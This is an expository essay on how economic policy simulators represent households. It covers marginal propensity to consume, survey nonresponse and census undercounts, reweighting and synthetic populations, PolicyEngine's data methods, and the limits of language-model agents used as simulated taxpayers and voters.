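Macroeconomic models long used a single representative household to stand for the whole population. *New economic windows on income and wealth* (2016) points out that such models cannot show how redistribution affects inequality, because they contain only one household. It adds that defenders would likely reply that real households differ but the approximation is close enough.

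Whether it is close enough depends largely on the marginal propensity to consume, the share of an extra pound that a household spends. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that households near their borrowing limit spend a large share of a windfall, while wealthy ones save most of it. In standard representative-household models, by contrast, *A Keynesian Intertemporal Synthesis (KIS) Model* (2025) puts the share spent out of a temporary gain close to zero, because the household spreads the money over its whole future. At an interest rate of 2%, a £100 windfall raises its spending by only about £2 a year.

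Suppose three households would spend 50%, 20% and 5% of any extra money. If a government gives them £100 each, they spend £75 in total. If it gives all £300 to the first household, spending rises by £150, and if it gives all £300 to the third, spending rises by £15. A representative household that spends the average share, 25%, would spend £75 in every case, which is correct only for the equal payment.

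Auclert, Rognlie and Straub (2018), in *The Intertemporal Keynesian Cross*, found that these differences change the estimated effect of government spending. A one-year version shows why. If $m$ is the marginal propensity to consume, output changes by

$$\Delta Y = \Delta G - m\,\Delta T + m\,\Delta Y$$

where $\Delta G$ is extra government spending and $\Delta T$ is extra tax. The last two terms are what households spend out of the change in their income after tax. If the government raises £100 in tax and spends it, output rises by £100 whatever $m$ is. If it borrows the £100 instead, output rises by $100/(1-m)$, which is £102 when $m$ is 0.02 and £133 when $m$ is 0.25.

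This version leaves out the later taxes that repay the debt. Auclert and colleagues include them by replacing $m$ with a set of numbers for how much households spend each year out of income received in any other year. They estimated these numbers from data and found that representative-household models cannot match them, but some models with unequal households can. In the models that match, £1 of deficit-financed spending eventually raises output by more than £1. In the standard representative-household model, it raises output by exactly £1 if the central bank holds the real interest rate steady. A finance ministry using the representative-household model would therefore underestimate how much deficit-financed spending can raise output in a slump, but not how much tax-financed spending can.

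Inequality also changes how a policy works. In a model with a single representative household, a cut in interest rates raises spending almost entirely because saving pays less. Kaplan, Moll and Violante (2018), in *Monetary Policy According to HANK*, found that when households are unequal, most of the effect comes from higher demand for labour, which raises incomes. The benefit to a poor household then depends on whether its members get more work.

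Modeling differences between households can have only a modest effect on totals, however. In *Decomposing HANK* (2023), a monetary stimulus equivalent to a quarter-point interest rate cut initially raises consumption by 0.5%. Effects that also occur in a model with a single representative household account for 0.4 percentage points of this rise, and redistribution between households accounts for the other 0.1.

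Simulating many separate agents does not by itself produce realistic spending. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 of the 100 language-model agents in their simulated town. Over the next two simulated weeks, the agents spent 3% to 4% of the money, much as a single representative household would. Estimates for real households are typically 20% to 50%.

### What newer simulators add

Three recent systems add variety in different ways: more roles, behaviour learned from data, and more facts about each household.

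| System | Differences it models | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| EconGym | Assets, education and, in one version, age | Sex, health, disability, ethnicity, care, family ties |
| Economic World Model | Assets, earning power, and past spending and hours | Unpaid work, sharing within households, tests of accuracy by sex, race or family type |
| S²-MAS | 36 fields, including household structure, income, debt and attitudes | Separate household members, job changes, benefits and other transfers |

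EconGym lets users combine 11 types of role to study 25 listed questions, from pension reform to monopoly. The roles are two kinds of individual, three government bodies, two kinds of bank and four kinds of firm, so most of the variety is among institutions. Mi and colleagues found that simulated populations resembled American survey data more closely as they grew from 10 people to 100,000, but the added people differ only in assets, education and age.

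Mi and colleagues used EconGym to test pension ages from 60 to 70 on 1,000 simulated people. Later retirement raised GDP and lowered average utility, and the pension fund lasted 15 years longer with a pension age of 70 than with 60. But the risk of death in the simulation depends only on age, while in reality poorer people tend to die younger. Raising the pension age from 65 to 70 takes half the pension years from someone who dies at 75 and a fifth from someone who dies at 90. Because EconGym omits the link between poverty and earlier death, it would understate the harm to poor people.

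The list of questions also includes how an inheritance tax affects the distribution of wealth. Yet EconGym's equations pool the wealth of everyone who dies and divide it equally among everyone who is born. If one person dies with £900,000 and another with £100,000, and two people are born, each newborn starts with £500,000. Because all heirs inherit the same amount, an inheritance tax in the simulation cannot narrow the gap between rich and poor heirs.

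*Economic World Model* keeps EconGym's economy but learns how households behave from the US Consumer Expenditure Survey. Mi and colleagues trained the model on records from 2014 to 2018 and tested it on records from 2020 to 2024. The simulated and real distributions overlapped by 94.9% for spending and 78.0% for working hours. These figures overstate the model's accuracy, because each prediction starts from what the same household did at an earlier interview. The reported errors imply that the model explained only about 22% of the variation in spending changes and 11% of the variation in changes in hours. It also predicted that only 7.0% of people had no paid hours, compared with 24.1% in the test data. That group includes full-time carers and many disabled people, so a planner would see too few of the people who depend most on benefits.

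S²-MAS describes each household in far more detail, but that detail affects behaviour less than one might expect. In one experiment, Li and colleagues offered 12 million synthetic households a loan for a large purchase, then raised the price and the credit limit from 20,000 to 30,000 yuan. All 2.4 million households whose decision-maker was 65 or over put off the purchase at both prices. Li and colleagues advise checking this result against what older people actually buy before using it to forecast demand. Housing tenure and attitudes to risk explained almost none of the variation in households' responses beyond what age and income explained.

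The households' decision rule mattered much more. In the study of China's 2018 tax cut, which gave the average household in the sample 221 yuan over three months, fully rational households spent an extra 250 yuan. Households simulated by a small language model trained on financial survey answers spent an extra 503 yuan, while those simulated by a larger one cut their spending by 904. The larger model also had the smallest average error in predicting what households actually spent that year. Accuracy in predicting spending levels therefore didn't show whether a model got even the direction of the response to the tax cut right.

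### When extra detail is justified

Simple agents make a model's recommendations easier to explain and require fewer assumptions about behaviour. With a flat tax and a known elasticity, anyone can trace the recommended rate back to the welfare weights and argue about them. Zheng and colleagues could not give an intuitive explanation of the taxes that their more complex economy produced. Every added trait also needs an assumption about how it changes behaviour, and the data soon become too sparse to support these assumptions. Two sexes, five age bands, four levels of education, disability or none, five family types and 12 regions make 4,800 groups. A survey of 20,000 people would average about four per group, far too few to estimate how each group responds to a tax. Guessing those responses makes the agents look more realistic but may make them less accurate.

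Extra detail is worth adding if data exist to support it and it could change which policy looks best, which depends on the question being asked. *A Further Look at the Propagation of Monetary Policy Shocks in HANK* (Alves, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) added a cost of adjusting capital to a model with unequal households. The effect of an interest-rate change on total consumption stayed the same, but more of it came through share prices and less through wages. A central bank could leave this detail out when forecasting total consumption, but anyone asking whether workers or shareholders gain would need it.

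Details about who people are are often easier to include in a simulation than details about how they behave. A simulator can record that someone is disabled or a lone parent, and report results for that group, without any theory of how such people make decisions. The UKMOD study, a static simulation, could therefore show that most lone mothers would lose money under the basic income it modelled.

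## Who is missing from the data and how synthetic populations are built

The UKMOD study could report the losses of lone mothers only because its data contained enough of them. Most policy simulators take their people from a household survey. Statisticians draw a sample of addresses, interviewers question whoever agrees to take part, and each household that answers gets a weight, the number of real households it stands for. Modellers may correct the answers with tax and benefit records. Some also generate a synthetic population, made up of invented people whose statistics match those of the real population. Real people can be left out at every stage, and this rarely happens at random.

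### How a missing group can reverse a result

Suppose a reform affects 1,000 people. 100 poor people gain £500 each, and the other 900 people lose £40 each. The gains come to £50,000 and the losses to £36,000, a net gain of £14,000. If 40 of the 100 poor people are missing from the data, the simulated gains fall to £30,000 and the reform appears to produce a net loss of £6,000.

Analysts usually correct for this by counting each of the 60 remaining poor people as 1.67 people, so that together they represent 100. This restores the gain of £14,000, which is correct if the missing 40 resemble the 60. But suppose people have to claim the money and the missing 40 never would, perhaps because they avoid both officials and interviewers. The reform would then lose £6,000, as the unweighted data happened to show, and reweighting would make the estimate wrong.

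The reform breaks even with 72 claimants. If all 60 people in the file claim, the result is positive or negative depending on whether more than 12 of the 40 people missing from it would also claim, which data on the 60 cannot show.

A model can match official spending on a benefit and still give the money to the wrong people. The National Academies' *Pathways to Reduce Child Poverty* (2026) describes how researchers compared US survey estimates of the Earned Income Tax Credit, which goes mainly to low-paid workers with children, with tax records. The survey's tax calculator assigned the credit to everyone eligible, although only about 80% received it. They argued that mistaken payments in the tax records offset this error, so the two totals were close.

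### People outside the count

Statisticians use census-based totals to decide how many people each survey respondent should represent, so errors in the census can spread to the survey. To check the 2020 US census, the Census Bureau interviewed a separate sample of people and looked for them in the census records. Suppose the census counts 900 people in a town, and the separate sample includes 200 residents, 180 of whom appear in the census. The census seems to have reached 90% of residents, so the estimated population is 900/0.9, or 1,000.

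The Census Bureau (2022) used this method to estimate that the national total was 0.24% too low, an error statistically indistinguishable from zero. The errors for some groups were much larger.

| Group | Net error in the 2020 census |
|---|---|
| American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations | −5.64% |
| Hispanic or Latino people | −4.99% |
| Black people | −3.30% |
| Children under 5 | −2.79% |
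| Men aged 18 to 29 | −2.25% |
| Renters | −1.48% |
| Homeowners | +0.43% |
| Non-Hispanic White people | +1.64% |
| Asian people | +2.62% |
| Women aged 50 and over | +2.63% |

If a modeller scaled a survey to these counts without correcting them, each Hispanic person would count for about 6.5% less than each non-Hispanic White person in every total the simulator produced. A planner that maximised total utility would in effect give Hispanic people a welfare weight lower by the same percentage, although nobody had chosen it.

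The gaps between groups also grew. The undercount of Hispanic people was only 1.54% in 2010, and the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) concluded that differences in coverage had widened over the decade. (The increases for Black people and for people on reservations were small enough to be due to chance, according to the Census Bureau.)

The check leaves out nursing homes, college dormitories and remote parts of Alaska, and it cannot detect people who avoid both the census and the follow-up survey. If another 50 people in the example town had avoided both, the estimate would still be 1,000. A second method, which uses birth records and other data instead of interviews, puts the undercount of children under 5 at 5.4%, almost twice the figure in the table.

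Household surveys also leave people out by design. Britain's main source for tax and benefit models, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) Family Resources Survey, covers only private households. DWP's *Family Resources Survey* (2026) lists the excluded groups as students in halls of residence, nursing home residents, soldiers in barracks, prisoners and people living temporarily in bed and breakfasts. The 2021 census found about a million people in communal accommodation in England and Wales, under 2% of the population. Leaving them out hardly affects an estimate of income tax revenue. But a model built on the survey cannot show how a change in care home charges affects residents, and a study of housing support would miss homeless families that councils have placed in bed and breakfasts.

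The International Labour Organization estimates that informal workers make up more than half of the world's workforce. They mostly live in ordinary households and may well answer a survey, but their earnings often appear in no tax record. A simulator built on tax records would record zero income for someone who earns £800 a month in cash. It would overstate that person's poverty and predict that a new sales tax costs them nothing, because it would treat them as having no money to spend.

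### People who don't answer

The Current Population Survey is the main American household survey and the source of the official unemployment and poverty rates. In March 2019, 82% of sampled households responded to it. The response rate was down to 67% in March 2024, according to the Census Bureau's *Using Administrative Data to Evaluate Nonresponse Bias* (2024), and 64% in November 2025, according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* Part of the latest decline followed that autumn's government shutdown. The Atlanta Fed's *More than missing data* (2026) reports that the rate fell almost 5 percentage points between the September and November surveys and suggests that the government may have sent households fewer advance letters.

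UK response rates are far lower. In 2024–25, 31% of eligible households took part fully in the Family Resources Survey, ranging from 23% in London to 47% in Northern Ireland. Overall, 47% of eligible households refused, and interviewers could not reach 12%. The most common reason for refusing was that people couldn't be bothered.

A low response rate does not by itself make an average wrong. If a share $r$ of households responds, the error in the unweighted average is

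$$\text{bias} = (1-r)\,(\bar{y}_R - \bar{y}_N)$$

where $\bar{y}_R$ is the average among households that respond and $\bar{y}_N$ the average among those that don't. If the two groups have the same average income, the bias is zero at any response rate. If respondents average £40,000 and the others £36,000, the survey overstates average income by £1,320 when 67% respond and by £2,760 when 31% do.

Brookings argues on these grounds that falling response has probably not distorted the main US economic statistics, and cites an estimate that bias may not appear until response drops below 30%. But when the Census Bureau linked sampled addresses to tax records, it found that since 2020 the households that respond have earned noticeably more than those that don't. Even after the usual weighting, the survey overstated incomes by 2% to 3% and understated poverty by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. In a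 country of over 330 million, 0.4 points is about 1.3 million people. This bias appeared at response rates more than twice the suggested 30%, so a general threshold is a poor guide to whether poor people are missing.

Falling response rates can also weaken data on small groups even without bias. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CPS Response Rates*, the Current Population Survey's estimates remain reliable, but a continued decline in response rates would erode its ability to detect real changes, particularly where samples are small.

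People who do respond can also give wrong answers. *The Distribution of Income and Consumption Using Linked Data* (Hong, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) finds that combining survey answers with administrative records brings income totals much closer to national accounts and other benchmarks than using the survey alone. Some answers are also second-hand. In the British survey's fully cooperating households, someone else answered for 24% of adults, which is a weak basis for studying how partners share money.

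The rich are hard to study because there are so few of them. A sample of about 16,300 households would include only one or two from the richest 0.01%, even if everyone responded. In Saez's formula, the best top tax rate rises with the average income at the top, and in a survey of this size that average could depend on whether a single household agreed to an interview.

### Survey weights and oversampling

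A household's weight starts as one divided by its chance of selection. In the 2024–25 Family Resources Survey, each address had about a 1-in-575 chance in England and a 1-in-182 chance in Northern Ireland, so the starting weights are 575 and 182. A simple correction for non-response divides these weights by the response rate. At London's response rate of 23%, a household there would represent 2,500 addresses, and one in Northern Ireland about 390. An unusual London household therefore has more than six times as much influence on the simulated population as a similarly unusual one in Northern Ireland.

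Statisticians then adjust the weights so that the survey matches known population totals. *Effect of Vintage 2025 Population Controls* (2026) describes how the US income survey uses totals by age, sex, race and Hispanic origin. This corrects for differences in response rates between these groups but not within them. If poor Black women in their thirties respond less often than richer Black women of the same age, the adjustment gives the missing women's weight to respondents who are richer on average, so the survey can still overstate incomes.

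Oversampling means interviewing a larger share of a small group than of everyone else, then giving each member a smaller weight. The British survey does this for Wales, where an address had a 1-in-333 chance of selection, and for Scotland, where it had a 1-in-403 chance. If a group makes up 1% of households, a proportional sample of 16,000 households includes 160 from that group. Sampling the group at four times the normal rate gives 640, each with a quarter of the weight, and halves the margin of error for the group's average income.

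Oversampling requires knowing where the group lives before the interviews start. An address shows that a household is in Wales, but not that someone in it is disabled or a lone parent. Oversampling also does not correct for non-response. If only the better-off members of a group answer, interviewing four times as many of them makes the estimate of the group's income more precise, but it will still be too high.

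### Fitting a table to known totals

Modellers often need to know how many people have a combination of traits, such as renting and being out of work, when official figures give only the total for each trait. Iterative proportional fitting is a standard way to estimate these counts. *GTA* (Lämmer, Colley and Ebel, 2026), a paper on simulating travel in Berlin, recommends it for populations where only the separate totals are available.

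Suppose a survey of 60 people in a small town finds 30 working homeowners, 10 working renters, 10 homeowners out of work and 10 renters out of work. The census counts 60 people who work and 40 who do not, and 60 who own their homes and 40 who rent. The method first scales the rows of the table (working and out of work) to the census totals. The 40 working people must become 60, so both working groups grow by half. The 20 people out of work must become 40, so both of those groups double. The table now has 65 owners and 35 renters, so the method scales the columns to 60 and 40. This slightly changes the row totals, so the method repeats both steps until the row and column totals match the census.

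| Group | Survey | After scaling rows | After scaling columns | Final fit | Real town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working owners | 30 | 45 | 41.5 | 42.3 | 45 |
| Working renters | 10 | 15 | 17.1 | 17.7 | 15 |
| Owners out of work | 10 | 20 | 18.5 | 17.7 | 15 |
| Renters out of work | 10 | 20 | 22.9 | 22.3 | 25 |

The final fit matches all four census totals. It also preserves the survey's odds ratio, which measures how strongly work and home ownership go together:

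$$\frac{30 \times 10}{10 \times 10} = 3$$

In the survey, there are three owners for every renter among people in work, and one owner for every renter among people out of work. Scaling a row or column either leaves both ratios unchanged or multiplies both by the same amount, so the first stays three times the second however many times the method repeats.

That is useful if the association in the survey is correct. The last column of the table shows a town where it isn't. Two-thirds of the people in the first three groups answered the survey, but only 40% of renters out of work did, which produces the survey figures above. The town's real odds ratio is 5. The fitted population has the right number of renters and of people out of work, but 11% too few people who are both, so a simulation would underestimate the cost of a rent subsidy for people without jobs by about 11%.

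Without a survey, the modeller has to assume how renting and being out of work are associated. Assuming no association means an odds ratio of 1 and gives only 16 renters out of work, so in this town even a survey with the wrong association is better than none. The remedy is an official count of people with both traits, such as the number who claim help with rent while out of work, since more totals for single traits would not help.

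### Linking survey answers to official records

Benefit records can supply such counts and replace wrong survey answers. In March 2026, DWP began publishing the Family Resources Survey with benefit records in place of most people's own answers about their benefits. DWP's *Family Resources Survey Transformation* (2026) explains that a program compares each adult's name, date of birth and postcode with the database of everyone who has a National Insurance number. The program accepts a match if the combination of details is at least 90% unique, and staff check doubtful matches by hand. DWP then looks up which benefits the person was receiving on the day of the interview, and how much. About 5% of adults can't be matched, and their own answers stay in the file.

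Until 2018, DWP needed people's consent to link their records. About two-thirds in Great Britain gave it, and DWP could match just over half of all respondents. It now relies on a different legal basis, informing people about the linking without asking their permission, and matches about 95%, including some who would have refused.

Before linking, the 2023–24 survey accounted for 98% of Britain's State Pension recipients, 67% of families on Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit, and 59% of people on Attendance Allowance, which supports disabled pensioners. Averaged across 15 benefits and tax credits over three years, linking cut the shortfall in recipients across the UK from 18% to 9%. But the shortfall after linking has grown each year, from 7% in 2021–22 to 13% in 2024–25. Linking can correct records only for people who took part in the survey, and DWP's *Family Resources Survey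 Transformation* (2024) attributes the remaining shortfall to a sample with too few benefit recipients. London has the lowest response rate and the lowest match rate, 87%, so its poorer residents are likely to be missing or misrecorded more often than most.

The two faults have opposite effects on measured poverty. In *A clearer picture of household incomes*, written for the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, Clegg (2026) reports that linking lowered the estimate of child poverty for 2023–24 by 2.8 percentage points, or about half a million children, because the records showed income that parents had not reported. DWP has postponed a new weighting method until next year. The method would bring the number of benefit recipients closer to the true figure, and Clegg expects that it could push the poverty rate back up by adding poor households to the data.

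The missing families also affect the estimated cost of reforms. After linking, the data for 2022–23 still contained 3.8 million families on Universal Credit, 1.1 million fewer than the true number. Based on this data, raising the benefit by £10 a week would appear to cost about £2.0 billion a year, but the real cost would be about £2.5 billion. Reweighting is safe in this case because the missing families are known to have claimed. It is riskier for a new benefit, where nobody yet knows who will claim, as in the 1,000-person example.

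A microsimulation calculates most benefits from the rules, so unreported payments distort its results less than they distort poverty statistics. Families missing from the survey distort both equally. UKMOD takes its households from the Family Resources Survey (van de Ven and Popova, 2026, *UKMOD Country Report*). *UKMOD B2026.03 and 2024 data*, published by CeMPA, the research centre that maintains the model, notes the linked revisions for 2021 onwards. De Henau and colleagues' basic income study came out five years before the linked data, so the survey behind it had neither correction.

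### From weighted records to invented people

In a microsimulation, one survey record can represent 575 households, but a simulation whose agents trade or travel must represent each person as a separate agent. Lämmer and colleagues scale down the survey weights until they add up to the number of agents wanted, then copy each person according to their scaled weight. A person with a scaled weight of 2.3 appears twice and has roughly a 30% chance of appearing a third time.

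Small simulations can leave out rare groups altogether. If a group makes up 1% of the population and a modeller draws 100 agents at random, there is a 37% chance that the simulation contains nobody from it. Karten and colleagues' tax simulation had 100 workers. A planner trained on a population without the group could not learn how its taxes affect that group, even if the survey had covered the group perfectly.

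Modellers turn to generative models when no single survey contains all the traits they need. These learn how traits occur together and then produce new people by drawing one trait at a time. For age, job and income, the calculation is

$$p(\text{age, job, income}) = p(\text{age})\; p(\text{job}\mid\text{age})\; p(\text{income}\mid\text{age, job})$$

The model draws an age, then a job plausible at that age, then an income plausible for both. Drawing each trait separately would give the right totals but could produce implausible people. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who earns $500,000 a year but can't afford health insurance. The paper also found that the more traits a language model invented, the further simulated election results moved from the real ones.

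A generative model has little data to learn from when a group is rare. If a survey contains four deaf lone fathers, the model can produce 4,000 of them, but their incomes will be based on those four men and on records of similar people. These records look like a large sample but contain no more information than the original survey. Modellers who publish a synthetic population could help by stating how many real records each group is based on.

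### How PolicyEngine corrects its data

PolicyEngine, a non-profit, publishes free models of the American and British tax and benefit systems, along with an unusually full account of how it adjusts the survey data behind them. For the American model, it starts with the Current Population Survey and makes two copies of every household. In the first copy, it keeps the reported incomes and adds items the survey doesn't cover, such as charitable donations. In the second, it replaces the reported incomes with estimates based on a public sample of tax returns.

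These estimates vary between similar people, as real incomes do. For example, to estimate tips for a 25-year-old worker with no children who earns $30,000, PolicyEngine looks at similar people in another survey, of whom 10% get no tips, half get less than $2,000 and 10% get more than $8,000. It picks a random point in that range instead of giving every such worker the average, so the simulated workers include some who would gain a lot from a tax break on tips and some who would gain nothing.

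However, the method can understate differences between groups. It estimates incomes from tax returns using only age, sex, number of dependants and the person's position in the tax filing. A disabled woman therefore gets an income from the same range as a non-disabled woman of the same age and family type. If disabled people earn 40% less than others in the first copy and about the same in the second, the combined file shows a gap of only about 20% when both copies count equally. Later reweighting would restore the gap only if some official total depended on it. The sources that PolicyEngine lists cover income, age, place, births, tax revenue and benefit use, but not disability or race.

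Next, PolicyEngine cuts the file to about 12,000 households. It keeps every household in the top 0.5% by income, because a random sample would lose most of them, and samples the rest. It then makes 430 copies of each household, places them in randomly chosen neighbourhoods across the country, and calculates each copy's taxes and benefits under the rules of its new state. Finally, it searches for the weights that best reproduce about 13,000 official totals. Leaving out some terms that keep the weights simple, it minimises

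$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i x_{ik} - T_k}{T_k}\right)^2$$

Here $T_k$ is an official total, such as food stamp spending in California, $x_{ik}$ is what household $i$ adds to it, $w_i$ is the household's weight and $K$ is the number of totals. This formula is an objective in the same sense as a planner's. A 10% error in a small state's food stamp spending counts as much as a 10% error in the nation's wages, and a group that appears in none of the totals has no influence on the fit.

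Copying households from one area to another lets users study a single congressional district, but most of the people in that district's file come from elsewhere. A household interviewed in Ohio can stand for one in Los Angeles. Its local taxes and benefits will be right, but any differences in habits between the two places that the totals don't capture will be lost.

In June 2026 PolicyEngine released *populace-us*, an alternative American file built separately, with detailed accuracy figures. The file matches 94.66% of its 3,704 official totals to within 10% and misses the other 200 or so by more. Amounts that were not fitted to their own official total can be less accurate. For example, the interest that people pay on money borrowed to invest is $7.2 billion in the file but about $24 billion in tax statistics, and PolicyEngine plans to add a total for it. Matching totals that a file was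 fitted to is a weak test, and PolicyEngine says of its British data that good results on such totals are to be expected.

PolicyEngine therefore also fitted both the new file and its older one to 2,965 totals and compared them on the other 739. The new file's error score was 0.037 and the older file's was 0.317. This is much better evidence, though some of the 739 may closely resemble totals used in the fitting, such as the total for the same benefit in a neighbouring state.

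Yet across all 3,704 totals, the older file was closer on 2,528 and the new one on 1,127. Both results can hold because the score squares each error. Missing ten totals by 2% each adds 0.004 to a sum of squared errors, while missing a single total by 50% adds 0.25. The older file is usually a little closer but sometimes badly wrong. Anyone studying one benefit in one state should check that total in both files before choosing one.

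The largest weights are another warning sign. In the older file, 21 households each represent more than 500,000 real households, and one of them represents about 1.05 million. If that household includes a disabled child, the simulated population includes at least a million more disabled children. The new file's largest weight is about 380,000 because PolicyEngine caps the weights.

The official totals can't correct everything in the older data either. PolicyEngine combines tax returns from 2015 with a survey from 2024, and acknowledges that its assumptions may fail for groups underrepresented in the tax sample. In a pilot, HM Treasury compared a version of PolicyEngine's British model with its own. Almost 60% of the National Insurance figures agreed to within 0.5%, but the income tax figures matched less well. The Treasury was not using the model in December 2024.

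### What privacy protection removes

People with rarer circumstances are easier to recognise in a published file, so agencies remove or blur the most unusual records. These are often the records that a study of small groups needs. The public version of the Family Resources Survey rounds some figures, caps others and leaves some out. Accredited researchers can apply to use the full version in a secure system.

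The American public file of 2015 tax returns omits 1,124 records with extremely large amounts and replaces them with four combined ones, according to the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group. It also caps the number of dependants on each return. The centre adds back extreme records from earlier years and uses a statistical model to estimate the missing dependants. This can restore the totals but can't identify which large families were poor. If a file capped dependants at three and a reform paid $1,000 per child, a family with six children would appear to gain $3,000 instead of $6,000. Large families are more common in some religious and ethnic communities, so the cap would understate those communities' gains most.

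Another protection is to add random noise to published counts, as the Census Bureau did for most of its detailed 2020 figures. If the noise typically changes a count by 5 people, the typical error is 0.1% for a group of 5,000 but 50% for a group of 10. A modeller who fits a synthetic population to the smaller group's count could halve that group or enlarge it by half.

Agencies can reduce the noise for small groups only by accepting a greater risk that someone will identify their members, who may include undocumented migrants or people hiding from a violent partner. Keeping detailed records in a secure system avoids part of this conflict, but then outsiders cannot freely check the simulations that use those records. Anyone can inspect the data in an open model such as PolicyEngine's, but the model has to use files that are already missing some of the rarest people.

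## Language models as simulated taxpayers and households

To simulate how a nurse would react to a tax, a modeller normally has to write a rule for the reaction. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) calls this a knowledge bottleneck and proposes using language models instead, because they have learned from human writing how people reason and choose. The modeller describes the nurse, and the language model generates the reaction. But the language model also fills in anything missing from the data, so it can be hard to tell which parts of a simulated person are based on evidence.

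### How the LLM Economist works

The LLM Economist, the tax simulator by Karten and colleagues, uses Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024, to simulate all 100 of its workers. Each worker has a fixed skill $s$ and chooses weekly hours $l$ between 0 and 100, earning a pre-tax income of $z = s\,l$.

Karten and colleagues draw the skills from a curve fitted to incomes in the Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey. They treat each income as the pay for a 40-hour week, which understates the hourly pay of part-time workers. Someone who earns $600 a week from 20 hours at $30 an hour is counted as a full-time worker earning $15 an hour.

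The prompt given to the model before it chooses a worker's hours includes advice. In one sample prompt, the advice is to raise hours because cutting them lowered the worker's utility. The workers' responses to tax therefore come largely from the utility formula, and much less from anything the model has learned about how nurses or shop assistants behave.

The planner runs on the same model. It receives the distribution of incomes and utilities, recent welfare scores and the best tax schedule so far. Once a year it can move the rate in each of the seven US federal tax brackets by up to 20 percentage points. At first it is prompted to try varied rates, and later to use the best rates found. The model's parameters never change, so it can learn only from the text it reads.

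### Two definitions of utility

In the first version, a worker's utility $u$ depends only on money and work, not on the persona's opinions. It is the isoelastic function described earlier, applied to income after tax and the equal repayment, minus a burden that grows with hours worked. A teacher and an entrepreneur with the same skill should therefore choose the same hours, and if they don't, at least one has failed to maximise utility.

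The second version subtracts a penalty $\phi$ whenever the language model decides that the persona is dissatisfied with the tax system:

$$u_{\text{bounded}} = u - (1-q)\,\phi$$

where $q$ is 1 for a satisfied worker and 0 for a dissatisfied one. In a published example, an entrepreneur earning about $180,000 has two thresholds: keeping at least 65% of the next dollar and paying less than 25% of income overall. The model works out 68% and 22%, and declares the entrepreneur satisfied. Suppose that $10,000 of this income falls in the top bracket that applies, and the planner raises that bracket's rate from 32% to 36%. The entrepreneur loses $400 but now keeps only 64% of the next dollar, which is below the threshold and could trigger the whole penalty.

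Language models set the penalty so high that a tax schedule one bracket away from what the worker wants halves the worker's utility. With $\eta = 0.5$, and ignoring the burden of work, this is equivalent to taking about $105,000 from someone with $140,000 after tax.

The objective divides each worker's utility by pre-tax income, and this weighting also applies to these opinions. If the penalty for dissatisfaction is the same for everyone, the dissatisfaction of a worker earning $20,000 lowers the score ten times as much as that of a worker earning $200,000.

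### How close the planner comes to the best taxes

The planner's score rose from 62% to 90% of the best welfare when tax years grew from 8 steps to 128. The planner had a similar number of attempts in both runs, with about 39 tax years in the 310-step run with short years and 47 in the 6,000-step run with long ones. This supports Karten and colleagues' explanation that workers need time to adjust. In their measurements, workers' utility levelled off within about 120 steps of a tax change, and years of 256 steps brought no further gain.

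The wording of the planner's prompt mattered nearly as much. The planner reached 84.9% of the best welfare when the prompt told it both to explore and to settle on the best rates. This fell to 77.9% without the instruction to explore and to 63.0% without the instruction to settle.

Karten and colleagues also compared the planner's taxes with the 2024 US federal rates and with taxes they attribute to Saez's method. In the version with seven brackets and the satisfaction penalty, the planner's taxes scored 93% higher than the federal rates, and the "Saez" taxes scored 114% higher than the federal rates. The researchers could not estimate a single elasticity for this version, so they produced the "Saez" taxes by varying the planner's own schedule and keeping the variant with the highest score, rather than by using Saez's formula.

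They did use the formula in a simpler version with three brackets and no satisfaction penalty, again starting from the planner's solution. The formula's taxes beat the planner's there too. The paper puts the planner's shortfall in these two comparisons at 10% to 35%, although its abstract reports an improvement on Saez's taxes.

The 93% gain over the federal rates is hard to interpret. If dissatisfaction halved a worker's utility, a tax schedule that moved every worker from dissatisfied to satisfied would double the score without changing anyone's money or hours. For one worker whose utility Karten and colleagues plot, the final taxes removed almost the entire dissatisfaction penalty. Much of the 93% could therefore come from changes in whether the language model rates workers as satisfied.

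### Voting for a planner

In another experiment, the personas vote every tax year on whether to keep the current planner or replace it with a challenger. The candidates publish their reasoning and a tax plan.

With three workers, two repeatedly elected each other and kept their utility at around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25% lower. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose sharply when a good schedule appeared and fell gradually under poor ones. Karten and colleagues describe these results as realistic politics that emerged without hard-coded rules. But two self-interested voters can always outvote a third, so the three-worker result follows almost directly from the set-up.

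The language model also wrote the campaigns. One sample platform proposes changes to a payroll tax credit and a 2-point tax rise on incomes above $1 million, with the rationale that this will sound fair to the median voter. The planner could not implement either change, because it sets only bracket rates and no bracket starts at $1 million.

The experiment includes no comparison with real voters. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated votes with real election results in seven countries. Its personas have incomes and taxes from an economic simulation, as well as a religion, a local area and a party they usually support, and they vote without seeing the parties' names. The best model correctly predicted which party won the most seats in Germany and Japan, but not in the United States, Britain, France, Italy or South Korea. The American simulation had only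 two parties, so a random guess would have had a 50% chance of being right.

The same model ranked the parties in roughly the right order in four countries, with a rank correlation above 0.6. However, the program had given the simulated voters the previous election's national vote shares, so a forecast that repeated the last result might have done as well.

Onami and colleagues also ran fictional elections with 100 voters and seven parties, in which people voted again after seeing a poll. They measured how concentrated the vote was by the effective number of candidates,

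$$\frac{1}{\sum_j f_j^2}$$

where $f_j$ is candidate $j$'s share of the vote. When the election had a single winner, this number fell from 2.89 to 2.45 with one model, gpt-oss-20b. With Llama-3.1-8B, the model behind the LLM Economist, it fell from 4.61 to 1.48, which is about what an 80–20 split between two candidates would give. Whether a simulated election is close or a landslide can therefore depend on which model casts the votes.

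### What came from data and what the model supplied

Only a few parts of the LLM Economist rest on data about real people.

| Part of the simulation | Source |
|---|---|
| Spread of earning power | Curve fitted to survey incomes |
| Age, occupation and gender | Survey totals for each trait separately |
| Seven tax brackets | US federal tax law |
| Value of money, burden of work, welfare weights | Researchers, following economic theory |
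| Attitudes to tax | Language model |
| Whether a worker is satisfied | Language model |
| Size of the penalty | Language model, using the researchers' rule of one half |
| Candidates' platforms and votes | Language model |

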